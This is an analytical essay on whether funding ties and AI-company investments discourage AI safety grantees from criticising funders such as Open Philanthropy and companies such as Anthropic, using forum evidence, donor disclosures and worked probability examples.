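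Some applicants get informal help. *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some* (2026) describes taking up a public offer by Liron Shapira, an SFF Recommender, to check whether draft project descriptions were clear. The writer thought his comments directly improved the application, considered such help enormously valuable for people outside the usual networks, and wanted SFF to make it a formal service. Until it does, the help goes to people who happen to see the offer and feel comfortable emailing someone who may later judge their application.

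### From explaining grants to being "less legible"

Until September 2016, Open Philanthropy generally published an in-depth account of most of its grants, according to its *Why we don’t write in detail about every grant*. In *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that this was no longer the default. Open Philanthropy would still write in detail about many grants, and would normally list the date, amount and recipient of the others. It had already been using the word "transparency" less, because Karnofsky thought the word implied that the organization explained everything.

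Karnofsky gave several reasons for publishing less about Open Philanthropy's grants. The arguments for grants had become harder to explain to outsiders, and two blog posts on the risks of advanced AI had taken him more than 70 hours. Program officers no longer wrote the public accounts of grants, so this work now required extra staff. Publishing a policy grantee's plans could help its opponents. In some areas, Open Philanthropy also risked harassment, or misunderstandings that would damage its reputation.

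These are sensible reasons, and he believed Open Philanthropy still shared far more than other funders. Foundations outside the field also keep some things private. In its *Information Sharing* policy, the MacArthur Foundation promises openness about grants but preserves "zones of confidentiality" for planning and deliberations.

Karnofsky said that the general public had provided few helpful criticisms, so Open Philanthropy relied mostly on the communities that knew its subjects best. In AI safety, many people in those communities wanted its money. If Open Philanthropy heard less from outsiders, it depended more on critics who had a financial reason to soften their criticism.

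By early 2024, applicants also had to consider the donors' opinions more carefully. In Open Philanthropy's review of 2023, Berger announced that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz would now have input into some decisions that staff would until recently have made alone. Vasco Grilo, a frequent commenter on the EA Forum, asked for examples. Three months later, when Good Ventures announced its exits, he wrote that he had received no answer.

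In the discussion of those exits, a commenter told Moskovitz that his remarks about specific decisions were much more informative than his general blog posts. Moskovitz replied that he was withholding details because additional information gave people more to attack. He described the attitude in EA communities as "give an inch, fight a mile" and said he would "choose to be less legible instead".

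His experience in that discussion partly supported him. Readers kept misunderstanding his comment about reputation even after he had corrected them several times. He eventually wrote that speaking up had probably been a mistake, and asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing. But one of the people who had misread him replied that his correction had been really helpful. This commenter suspected that confusion had built up because there had been less explanation lately, and that more of it surfaced when somebody did engage. Without a published list of the exits, people examined his comments for clues.

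### How guesses replace information

Grantees who lack an official answer may treat a casual remark as one. Oliver Habryka concluded, mostly from such remarks, that Open Philanthropy did not want him to build grantmaking systems. He said this discouragement affected the work more than the refusal of money did. A program officer who says over lunch that a project seems like a waste of time may be giving a personal opinion, but a grantee whose renewal is due in six months can easily hear it as an instruction.

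Grantees can also misread a funder's silence. One EA Forum user kept a tally of private messages to Open Philanthropy staff and found that 22 of 42 attempts had received at least one reply by April 2024. This is only one person's experience, and the user considered the staff reasonably responsive. But someone who criticized Open Philanthropy and then got no reply might take it as a snub, even though nearly half of this user's attempts also went unanswered.

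Grantees can also copy earlier winners. Both SFF and Open Philanthropy have referred applicants to past grants, though Open Philanthropy warned that its priorities change. A list of winners doesn't show why they were funded. Suppose 2% of applicants have publicly criticized a funder, and the funder ignores this when choosing 50 grantees. There is about a 36% chance that none of the 50 will be a critic. An applicant who studied the list might conclude that successful applicants keep quiet, and do the same. Nobody has shown how often applicants reason like this, but Open Philanthropy staff have said that most guesses about its refusals are wrong, and Luke Muehlhauser's complaint about growing misconceptions suggests that people were also guessing about its strategy.

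Grantees may also guess at how funders treat one another's money. In the discussion of Open Philanthropy's 2024 review, a commenter reported hearing that Open Philanthropy had promised a grant to an AI safety project and then cut it by exactly the amount the project received from SFF. The commenter soon apologized for getting the order of events wrong. Someone involved in the project explained that the $200,000 from SFF had arrived while Open Philanthropy was still considering the application. Open Philanthropy then offered the amount for the project's smaller budget, minus $200,000. It had broken no promise, but that person still thought it wrong for one funder's money to replace another's so completely.

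Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, said Open Philanthropy had made a similar deduction from his own grant, which he found extremely reasonable. But he warned that such deductions could encourage grantees to be dishonest about other funding. Suppose a funder would give a project $500,000 and SFF has already given it $200,000. If the funder deducts all of SFF's money, an honest applicant has $500,000 in total, while one who conceals the SFF grant has $700,000. If the funder deducts only half, the honest applicant has $600,000, so concealing the grant gains an applicant $100,000 instead of $200,000. Habryka thought funders should generally deduct only part of other grants. An Open Philanthropy employee agreed that deducting the full amount after agreeing to fund something was not good, but wanted to know more about the case.

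Nobody in the discussion admitted to hiding a grant. But even an honest grantee has less reason to look for a second donor if they expect the first to reduce its grant by the amount the second gives. The second donor would make them less dependent on the first, but wouldn't pay for any more work.

### What does a refused critic prove?

Suppose a grantee thinks there is a 10% chance that a funder punishes critics. A funder that punishes critics would refuse 90% of those who apply, and one that doesn't would refuse 60% of them for ordinary reasons. The grantee then hears that the funder has refused a critic.

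Out of 1,000 situations like this, the funder would be punitive in 100 and would refuse the critic in 90 of those. It would be fair in the other 900 and would still refuse the critic in 540. So 90 of the 630 refusals, or about 14%, would come from a punitive funder. One refusal should raise the grantee's belief that the funder is punitive only from 10% to about 14%.

Each further refusal multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Five independent refusals multiply them by about 7.6, which raises the grantee's belief from a mild suspicion to about 46%, even though the grantee has seen no evidence of the funder's reasons.

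This could change what the grantee says. The director from the earlier examples has $200,000 at stake and values a criticism at $10,000. Speaking makes a punitive funder 30 percentage points more likely to refuse the grant, so the expected cost of speaking is $60,000 times the probability the director assigns to the funder being punitive.

| What the director has heard | Belief that the funder punishes critics | Expected cost of speaking |
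|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | $6,000 |
| One refused critic | 14% | $8,600 |
| Two independent refusals | 20% | $12,000 |
| Five independent refusals | 46% | $27,500 |
| Five independent refusals and one funded critic | 17% | $10,500 |
| Five stories, if ten critics applied and people retell only refusals | 12% | $7,100 |

The director would publish after hearing one story of a critic being refused funding, but not after hearing two. One funded critic is stronger evidence that the funder is fair than three refusals are that it is punitive, because a punitive funder would support only 10% of critics and a fair one would support 40%.

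People are much more likely to retell refusals than successes. The last row assumes that ten critics applied and that the director would never hear about a success. From five stories of refusal, the director can then conclude only that the funder refused at least five of the ten. A fair funder would refuse that many about 83% of the time and a punitive one almost always, so the stories barely help the director tell them apart. If the director learned that the other five critics had all received grants, the director's belief that the funder is punitive should fall below 0.1%.

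The stories may not be independent either. When the commenter described the reduced grant, someone else replied that they had also heard about the case. The director could easily mistake two such reports for separate cases.

The example also depends on how often the funder refuses everyone else. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by the fund's departing chair, the LTFF received 878 applications and made 263 grants between March 2022 and March 2023. If a fair funder refuses 70% of critics, roughly in line with those figures, instead of 60%, five refusals raise the belief to only 28%. An applicant who doesn't know the refusal rate can't make this correction.

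A funder that refuses many people without explanation can frighten its grantees even if it has never punished anyone. Outsiders also can't detect real punishment if the funder sends critics the same polite letter as everyone else it rejects.

### Are the funders' reasons for silence good ones?

Staff time is the most common reason for not giving applicants feedback. The LTFF did not fund 177 of the 211 applications it received in 2020, and it did not fund 615 in the year ending in March 2023. Spending 15 minutes explaining each of those 615 decisions would have taken about 154 hours, or nearly four working weeks, and the fund's managers were part-time. Hiring someone to write the explanations would save less time than it seems, because the managers would still have to check them. But choosing one reason from a short list might take two minutes per application, or about 20 hours in total.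 A shortage of time is therefore a poor excuse for giving no feedback at all, even if it justifies not writing careful feedback.

SFF may also have no single reason to give for a refusal, because its algorithm combines several people's judgements. It could still tell applicants how many Recommenders had fully evaluated their application, so they would at least know whether the refusal was based on much evaluation.

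Funders also want to avoid hurting people. An LTFF manager wrote that when the fund seriously considered a project and then rejected it, the reason was usually the applicant or how well they suited the project. Many applicants would find that painful to read. Publishing such reasons could also damage their careers, and the manager worried that other funders would copy the fund's highly subjective decisions. These are strong arguments against publishing reasons, but weaker ones against giving them privately to applicants who ask. An applicant who hears nothing may imagine something worse than the truth, or blame the rejection on a criticism they made that the funder never noticed.

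A written reason for rejection could cause legal trouble if it accused the applicant of misconduct. The LTFF manager cited confidentiality rather than lawsuits, and some of the fund's assessments included private information that it could not share even with other funders. A funder with such information may have to stay vague to protect a referee. It does not have that excuse for being vague when the budget was too large or the proposal fell outside its scope.

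Funders may also fear that people will exploit detailed explanations. Applicants who know exactly what a funder likes can write proposals to match, which makes it harder for a grantmaker to find out what they really think. But the funders already publish their general criteria, and a track record is difficult to fake.

It would be harder to stop people from exploiting a promise to protect critics. Someone with a weak proposal could criticize the funder shortly before applying, then call the refusal retaliation. The funder could answer only by explaining what was wrong with the proposal, which would be much easier if it had written down its reasons before the accusation.

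## Do ties to AI companies discourage grantees from criticizing them?

Some AI safety donors have invested in AI companies, and some are friends or relatives of the people who run them. Most of the worry about these ties concerns Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, because donors have closer ties to it than to its competitors.

### Grants, a marriage and shares

The oldest of these ties was to OpenAI. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended granting it $10 million a year for three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), the main benefit would come from the partnership, not the money. Holden Karnofsky, then executive director of Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board, help oversee its safety and governance work, and visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI came soon, a company at the front of the research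 would probably have far more influence than groups working only on reducing risk.

A funder that hopes to influence a company from inside has a strategic reason to want its grantees to stay polite toward the company. There is no evidence that Open Philanthropy asked any of its grantees to do so.

Open Philanthropy disclosed several personal ties along with the grant. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. In August 2017, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such disclosures and removed most of the old ones from its website, according to policy text quoted by an EA Forum user.

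The Amodeis left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Daniela Amodei, who was by then married to Karnofsky, became its president. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 and has said he has "a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI via my spouse". He joined Anthropic in January 2025, as Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*. He works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its most powerful models.

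Karnofsky no longer ran Open Philanthropy when he joined Anthropic. But under its older rule for grants, program officers had to consider whether he could easily imagine supporting most of what they recommended. Anyone considering a campaign against Anthropic while he was in charge would have faced that rule, and might reasonably have decided not to propose one. There is no public evidence that he ever blocked a grant to protect the company.

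The donors' own investments are easier to establish. Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main donor, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. He later explained that, as he understood it, the founders didn't want venture capitalists' desire for profit to play a big part in their early strategy. Someone replied that venture capitalists were already interested enough to have provided a few hundred million dollars anyway.

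Dustin Moskovitz was another early investor in Anthropic. FTX, whose founder was also funding AI safety work, invested $500 million before collapsing. Its bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024 for $884 million to repay customers. For a time, three of the field's best-known donors had money in Anthropic, so a researcher who left one of them over its stake could easily have ended up funded by another.

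Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally, according to a spokesperson cited in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The transfer removes their private gain, but the shares will still fund more charity if Anthropic does well. They have not named the nonprofit, so a grantee can't tell whether that money might fund their own next grant.

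How much an investor should care about criticism depends on what the critic wants. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a law that reduced Anthropic's value by 1% would cost its shareholders $15 billion, and an investor with a 0.5% stake would lose $75 million. A blog post complaining about one of Anthropic's safety reports would probably cost investors nothing. So the financial tie is a much better reason to expect trouble for people who want to slow AI development than for those who want a company to test its models more carefully.

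Tallinn doesn't fit this argument well, because he invested in Anthropic but also wants speed limits on AI. If donors chose what to support based only on their shares, SFF's priorities would be very different.

### Donations from Anthropic's staff

Anthropic filed publicly for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026, as reported in NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). Its shares began trading on 19 November. OpenAI also plans to list, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has ruled out listing in 2026.

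The listing valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. KSL put Coefficient Giving's total for all causes since 2014 at just over $8 billion. If the founders spent 5% of their $112 billion on AI safety over ten years, they would give $560 million a year, roughly as much as the whole field received in 2025, according to Manifund's figures.

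Other employees may give large amounts too. Anthropic adds three shares for each share that longer-serving staff donate, and one for each share that newer staff donate. TechCrunch estimates that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company could add about $53 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

Much of this money is still only promised. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders can withdraw their voluntary pledges, and the share price fell below the offer price within days of the IPO, according to *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, an article in the Swedish business outlet Dagens PS. Not all of the money will go to AI safety, because many of the likely donors also care about global health or animals.

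But a promise alone can affect what people say. Suppose a longer-serving employee is thinking of giving shares worth $250,000 to a small research group, which would receive $1 million after the company's contribution. The group's director puts the chance of the gift at 20%, and thinks it would fall to 5% if the group published a harsh report on Anthropic. The expected cost of publishing is 15% of $1 million, or $150,000. If the director values the report at $10,000, as in the earlier examples, the group won't publish it.

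Some Anthropic employees might prefer to fund a group that had just criticized their employer, perhaps because they agreed with the criticism. A director who expected this would be more willing to publish such criticism. Employees who pledged billions because they worry about AI have different motives from ordinary shareholders, and nobody knows yet how they will treat critics.

Anthropic's revised scaling policy, whose development Karnofsky led, calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. According to Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Karnofsky acknowledged that many Anthropic employees belong socially to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A nonprofit might therefore have to refuse their donations to keep its claim to independence,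 which could leave it short of money.

An EA Forum user predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer expected much of the money to go to evaluation, alignment research and pragmatic policy work, and thought PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, was unlikely to get much of it. If that is right, the money will probably affect criticism through selection. Groups that Anthropic's staff already like will grow, and the company's fiercest critics will become a smaller part of the field, even though they criticize it as much as before.

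Grantees also face personal pressures. In February 2026, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Someone who criticizes Anthropic may meet its staff socially the following month, and may later want a job there.

Wild Animal Initiative, which lost about half its budget when Good Ventures left its field, is one of the groups preparing for this money. Its director, Cameron Meyer Shorb, told the Associated Press that he had spoken to a couple of Anthropic employees, and that relationships with the advisers who help donors plan might matter more. He described the group's approach as "gentle and slow and respectful". Wild Animal Initiative gives up little by taking this approach because it has no particular reason to criticize an AI company, but a group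 that evaluates Anthropic's models would have to reconcile it with a job that may require criticizing the company.

### Money and access from the companies themselves

A company that funds research can write its wishes into a contract. The best-known example concerns Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that Open Philanthropy also supported. Epoch used money from OpenAI to build FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. The public learned of OpenAI's role only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced an unusually high score on the test for its o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying, and OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions.

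Epoch later acknowledged that it should have been more open. Its contract barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and it regretted not bargaining harder for permission to tell the mathematicians sooner.

Epoch had agreed to keep quiet, so its silence was not self-censorship in the usual sense. There is also no evidence that the money made Epoch judge OpenAI more favorably. But the secrecy affected other people's ability to criticize, because a mathematician who objects to working for OpenAI can't refuse or complain without knowing that OpenAI is the customer.

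METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, or from people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It has also turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch does accept money from large AI companies. The nonprofits FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published conflict-of-interest policy on gifts from AI company employees when Transformer asked in 2026.

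An evaluator that refuses a company's money can still depend on the company for access. It needs the developer's permission to test a model before release, and a developer that disliked the last report could offer less time or less access for the next one. The possible loss *L* in the earlier arithmetic then includes the evaluator's ability to do its work at all, which no other donor can replace. An evaluator might therefore soften its criticism even if it is well funded, though it is unknown whether any has done so.

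OpenAI's charitable money is growing too, and the company or its nonprofit has often controlled when it is given and who receives it. In November 2025, OpenAI let current and former staff donate their shares, 18 months later than planned, and gave them little time to decide, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025). Charities counting on those donations had to wait until OpenAI allowed them.

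According to an AI-generated summary on *OpenAI Inc*, an Impala page for fundraisers, OpenAI's nonprofit gave $7.6 million to 34 recipients in 2024 and accepted proposals only by invitation. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, about 33 times as much. Outsiders still can't apply, so researchers who want some of that money have to hope the foundation's staff think well of them, which gives them a reason to be careful about what they write where the staff may read it.

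### The claim that funders protect Anthropic

Much of the evidence that ties to AI companies already restrain people consists of a few short remarks. One LessWrong commenter reported hearing "a few people in the community" complain that Open Philanthropy made it harder to advocate publicly for AI safety policies, out of fear of how this might affect Anthropic.

This is weak evidence because the commenter was repeating what others felt and didn't name a policy, grant or conversation. It is also unclear from the remark whether Open Philanthropy had told anyone to hold back or whether people had guessed what it wanted.

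Another participant in that discussion thought that people close to Open Philanthropy had chosen to work with AI companies and national security interests, and that the compromises this required were helping to keep the race going. They asked whether anyone had specific experiences of Open Philanthropy making advocacy harder, but nobody appears to have offered one, even anonymously. People with such experiences might have kept quiet for the reasons the commenter described, so the lack of examples doesn't refute the claim, but without any, the claim doesn't deserve much confidence.

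Holly Elmore, who heads PauseAI US, has made a much bolder accusation publicly and under her own name. She says Coefficient Giving does not fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She knows firsthand that PauseAI US has no grant from Coefficient, but she is inferring the motive. A grantmaker with no ties to Anthropic might also turn the group down because it thinks that protests achieve little or that a pause is a bad idea. Whatever the reason, the lack of a grant has not stopped Elmore from criticizing Coefficient.

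Her experience could still make others more cautious. A group that wanted both a grant from Coefficient and a pause in AI development might call for something milder, such as better testing, after seeing how PauseAI US fared.

The Midas Project's experience is closer to direct evidence about funding for criticism. The watchdog campaigns for AI companies to improve how they govern themselves and evaluate risks. It had started with about $25,000 and some volunteers, and in late 2024 it sought another $119,000 to last until mid-2025. It told potential donors on the EA Forum that some institutional funders found such work hard to support because it was so adversarial, and that they worried mainly about reputational and legal risk.

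The Midas Project had received this feedback itself, though it did not name or quote the funders. The reasons it gave did not involve friendship with Anthropic or shares in it. A foundation with no ties to any AI company might also worry that a campaign would end in a lawsuit. The watchdog also admitted that it did not yet have a strong record of changing companies' behavior, which is an ordinary reason for a funder to hesitate.

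The group's other money came mostly from individuals, but it expected a grant from SFF soon. Tallinn, despite his stake in Anthropic, was about to fund a group whose purpose was to put pressure on companies like Anthropic. This is strong evidence that his investment had not made him intolerant of criticism, but other grantees can infer little from it about Moskovitz.

Both PauseAI US and The Midas Project wanted money to run campaigns. Someone with a grant to study what happens inside AI models can criticize Anthropic in an evening at no cost to the funder, but a campaign needs money for salaries and perhaps lawyers. A funder can therefore tolerate criticism from all its grantees and still, by declining to fund campaigns, leave the field with very little organized opposition to AI companies.

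### Muehlhauser's answer and the list of examples

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, responded to such suspicions in November 2024. He wrote that the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions, and that people should celebrate and protect whistleblowers. He said several of Open Philanthropy's grantees regularly criticized the companies in official statements, as did many of those grantees' senior employees, but he thought this happened "too infrequently". He added that organizations Open Philanthropy had directed money to regularly proposed policies that nearly all the leading companies seemed to oppose.

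He also conceded that some organizations might prefer money from funders without Open Philanthropy's and Good Ventures' past or present connections to AI companies.

If grantees believed Muehlhauser, they would think it much less likely that criticizing OpenAI or Anthropic would lose them a grant. But he was giving his own opinion, and by then the staff could no longer count on Good Ventures to approve what they recommended. Oliver Habryka replied to him with a warning that public criticism of Good Ventures or Moskovitz could very well affect a grant. Although Habryka was a very harsh critic of the donor, his warning did not contradict what Muehlhauser said about criticizing AI companies.

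Some people doubted that grantees criticized the companies as often as Muehlhauser had suggested, so he followed up with examples a colleague had collected, which he called a convenience sample. The list has 32 links: 29 posts on X, one longer blog post, an index that grades AI companies on safety, and an open letter about employees' right to warn the public.

After a reader asked whether two of the writers were really grantees or employees, Muehlhauser's colleague checked again and found that two posts were by journalists at Future Perfect, a section of Vox that Open Philanthropy had never funded. Excluding those leaves 27 posts on X by 16 people. Some of the 16, including Julian Hazell and Alex Lawsen, were Open Philanthropy staff and did not depend on a grant renewal. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, wrote six of the posts. His are more informative than most because the head of an organization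 has to worry about its whole budget.

The list shows that some of Open Philanthropy's grantees have criticized AI companies, but it can't show how many hold back. Suppose 300 funded people each had one criticism they wanted to post, and fear kept 90% of them silent. The other 30 would still post, and a colleague looking for examples could compile a list of about this length. Without fear, there would be 300 posts, but a colleague who stopped after finding 30 would have a list of the same length.

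The dates of the posts suggest another limit. Each X link encodes the time of posting, and 21 of the 27 posts come from four weeks of 2024. Thirteen appeared between 17 May and 6 June, when OpenAI was facing criticism for agreements that discouraged departing staff from speaking against it. Another eight appeared between 25 September and 1 October, when senior people were leaving OpenAI, the company was reportedly planning to remove itself from its nonprofit's control, and California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill. Many of these posts were probably about OpenAI, at a time when criticizing it was easy and popular.

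By 2024, Open Philanthropy's closest remaining ties were to Anthropic. A grantee who feared offending people close to Anthropic might still feel free to attack OpenAI, its main competitor, and might even expect approval for it. Criticism of OpenAI is therefore a poor test of whether grantees are afraid to criticize Anthropic.

At least one example, the longer blog post, concerns Anthropic directly. It is a set of reflections on the company's research into sparse autoencoders, a method for finding recognizable concepts inside a model. Several grantees also helped grade Anthropic and its competitors for the safety index. So grantees did criticize or assess Anthropic under their own names, but the list contains few clear cases.

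Grantees could have reasons other than fear for rarely criticizing Anthropic. Many people in AI safety think Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, and would criticize it less whoever funded them. Separating that opinion from fear would require comparing grantees with similarly informed people who have no such funding. If grantees published ten criticisms of OpenAI for each one of Anthropic, and the comparison group published three, the ties would be a serious possible explanation for the difference. Even then, the funder might have chosen people who already liked Anthropic.

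A later example is stronger than most of the list. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. Transformer disclosed this in its March 2026 article on donations from Anthropic's staff. The article warned that groupthink could result if billions of dollars went to nonprofits that share Anthropic's outlook. It quoted Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher, on the difficulty of paying people to hold you accountable, and repeated Elmore's accusation against Coefficient itself. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, takes no money from companies that develop frontier AI and did not accept gifts from their employees at the time.

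Journalists have more reason than most grantees to publish criticism of their funders, because readers would stop trusting a news outlet that protected its funder. A policy group that had the same funder but didn't depend on readers' trust might have left out Elmore's accusation.

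## How strong is the case that the chilling is overstated?

Some people who think the fear of funders is exaggerated believe that few grantees hold anything back, or that those who do have reasons unrelated to money. Others accept that some people keep quiet but think the funders have done nothing wrong. Only the first group is disputing the size of the effect, since a donor can act within its rights and still leave a field with too little criticism.

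### Prizes for criticism

Sceptics can easily show that criticism is common and that funders have paid for some of it. In 2022 a contest for criticism of effective altruism attracted 341 entries, and the judges awarded a total of $120,000 to 31 of them. A program of Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund provided the money, and the Centre for Effective Altruism helped to organize the contest, according to *Announcing a contest*.

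Open Philanthropy later paid for challenges to its own opinions about AI. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports that it received 135 submissions about when transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. It gave a separate $75,000 prize to a forecasting group because it was still interested in challenges to the worldview behind its AI grants. In a comment on the EA Forum copy of the announcement, Schukraft acknowledged that the winning entries were more sceptical of AI risk than Open Philanthropy was, but said they had not moved the judges' views "a ton". Even so, a funder that pays people to argue that its main worry is exaggerated is not trying to suppress all dissent.

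Some critics have done well without a contest. The former researcher who called the argument about pseudonyms self-fulfilling mentioned Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was richly rewarded for criticizing EA views on economic growth when he was a teenager or close to it. The researcher also mentioned a popular post, by authors unknown to the researcher, that used interest rates to dispute EA forecasts about AI.

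Prize money alone can't do much about grantees' fear of losing funding. The average entry in the 2022 contest earned about $350. For a director with a $200,000 grant, that would make up for less than a 0.2% perceived risk of losing it. A contest could have a larger effect by convincing grantees that funders don't mind criticism, but that depends on what kind of criticism wins.

### Shallow and deep critique

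*EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, an extract from the anonymously written *Doing EA Better*, argues that the EA movement welcomes shallow critiques and resists deep ones. A shallow critique suggests a technical adjustment or a change of emphasis, usually in the movement's own jargon. One example it gives is a proposal to rate a charitable program 12% higher. A deep critique suggests that something fundamental is wrong, or criticizes powerful people. It may also sound like an outsider's work or come from a different political tradition.

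These features don't always occur together, so it helps to look at beliefs and power separately.

| Entry in the 2022 contest | Prize | Questions a core belief? | Criticizes a powerful person or organization? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bates on the cost-effectiveness model of GiveWell, the charity evaluator | $25,000 | No, mainly methods | Yes, but admiringly |
| Jennifer Lin on an influential forecast of AI timelines | $20,000 | In part | Only on technical grounds |
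| Lukas Gloor on population ethics | $20,000 | Yes | No |
| Nuño Sempere on Open Philanthropy's criminal justice grants | $5,000 | No | Yes |
| Michael Nielsen's notes on effective altruism | $5,000 | Yes | Not mainly |
| A pseudonymous essay on conflicts of interest | None | In part | Yes, Bankman-Fried |

The anonymous authors were largely wrong about this contest when it came to beliefs. Gloor won one of the largest prizes for rejecting the usual approach to a central question in the movement's ethics. Smaller prizes went to the philosophers David Thorstad and Richard Pettigrew, who questioned common arguments for focusing on existential risk.

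There is less evidence that critics can safely attack powerful people. The best example is Sempere's essay, which reviewed $200 million in grants and concluded that they had done less good than Open Philanthropy's other grants in global health and development. The judges praised Sempere for taking on such an important organization, though at least one thought part of the essay insinuated too much. But the other two runners-up that criticized particular organizations were by people using pseudonyms. This may mean little, since Bates also entered under a username and was not attacking anyone.

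One forum user later counted only four of the 31 winners as criticism of effective altruism itself. Those four won $12,000, or 10% of the prize money. That would suggest bias only if such essays made up much more than 10% of the good entries, and nobody seems to have counted how many of the good entries were essays of this kind.

The losing essays may also have had ordinary faults. A judge who read 170 entries reported in *What I learned from the criticism contest* that they contained dozens of new points, but that most people repeated old ones, some from 2011. The judge admitted that the repetition could mean either that the movement ignores its critics or that critics don't read one another. Another judge suspected that the more an entry questioned the movement's foundations, the less practical its recommendations were.

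Even the essay on conflicts of interest, the anonymous authors' main example, is weak evidence. Only 9% of entries won anything, so a single loss needs no special explanation. One judge listed the essay among entries that deserved attention or had narrowly missed a prize, and agreed that depending on a few donors was an important risk.

The anonymous authors' definition also makes it too easy to dismiss counter-examples, because someone can always call a prize-winning critique shallow. One commenter asked them for a single high-quality deep critique that had not received proper consideration, and another reader could offer only the essay on conflicts of interest. A third objected that the authors treated the rejection of anti-capitalist arguments as closed-mindedness without showing that the arguments were good.

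A commenter under *EAs should read more deep critiques of EA, especially external ones* had a different idea of a deep critique, blaming the movement for the existence of the three leading AI companies and saying Anthropic was doing more harm than good. Judging by the organizers' summaries, none of the public winners made that argument. This kind of criticism would also most embarrass a donor with shares in Anthropic.

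The prizes are therefore a good reason to lower estimates of how much people fear disagreeing about ideas, but a weaker reason to lower estimates of how much they fear offending donors. The evidence is also getting old. In *Prizes for EA red teaming*, a forum user who understood that the contest had ended because FTX had paid for it asked whether there would be more prizes.

### The missing case of punishment

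The most detailed sceptical reply to Cremer and Kemp's paper, *Democratising Risk*, came from a commenter who had spent three years at the Centre for Effective Altruism and was about to join Open Philanthropy. The commenter had attended two meetings of the movement's leaders and heard many private conversations between leaders and large donors, and could not imagine these people cutting off a grantee over a well-argued critique. The commenter argued that if things were as bad as critics claimed, there should have been "at least one smoking gun", but had looked and found none.

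The commenter also checked particular claims. Open Philanthropy had repeatedly funded Cremer's institute, which employed dozens of researchers, and it seemed inconceivable to the commenter that one paper would end that funding. Kemp's institute did not appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, so it had no Open Philanthropy grant to lose. Émile Torres had said they spent months collecting reports of censorship, but the commenter found only one concrete incident in the resulting article's section on people being cancelled, a moderator's deletion of a Facebook post in 2013.

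This testimony is useful because it comes from someone who would probably have heard about some kinds of punishment, but that person also admitted to being more trusting than average and had just taken a job with the funder. If a reader thought there was a 20% chance that Open Philanthropy had punished critics, and a 50% chance that an insider like this would have found out if it had, the failed search should lower the reader's estimate to about 11%.

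A lack of documented punishments shouldn't lower the estimate of chilling much further, because some punishments would leave no evidence. In March 2025, Ozzie Gooen, who has done some grantmaking, gave an illustration in *Ozzie Gooen's Quick takes* (2020), a long-running thread of short posts. He did not claim that it had happened. In his example, someone at Open Philanthropy reads a post that upsets them, silently holds a grudge and later doesn't fund the writer, who never learns why. Gooen concluded that it makes sense for people who want funding to be extra cautious.

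Dustin Moskovitz had just written in the same discussion that Open Philanthropy could withhold funding only after the fact, and "at great community reputational cost". He was explaining how little control he had over people in the movement and did not mention punishing critics, but if he was right, the damage to Open Philanthropy's reputation should also discourage retaliation. That protection depends on other people noticing. If Open Philanthropy stopped funding a well-known group after a public quarrel, hundreds of people would ask why. Hardly anyone would notice if it rejected an unknown researcher's first application, so people with little power probably get less protection.

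Sarah Cheng, who works on the EA Forum, could not recall anyone at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of this sort of community work, ever asking her to change the forum, where many of the funder's critics post. Open Philanthropy staff did give feedback, which she weighed by how well she thought they understood the forum. Her employer depends on Open Philanthropy, and her employer's chief executive used to work there. She warned that other grantees' experience might differ.

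The anonymous authors answered that a chilling effect prevents the very examples people ask for. But silenced work can leave a trace. If a senior colleague stops a paper, there is still a draft, an author and perhaps several reviewers. Cremer and Kemp's many reviewers would have known about their paper even if it had never been published.

If fear of funders keeps grantees quiet, they should become more critical after they retire, find a job in another field or secure several years of funding from someone else. If they say much the same as before, they probably weren't withholding much. Reviewers and co-authors should also know of abandoned drafts and why they were abandoned. Finding few such drafts after a serious search would be much stronger evidence against chilling than the lack of a proven act of retaliation, because people can fear a punishment that never happens.

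### Most refusals have ordinary causes

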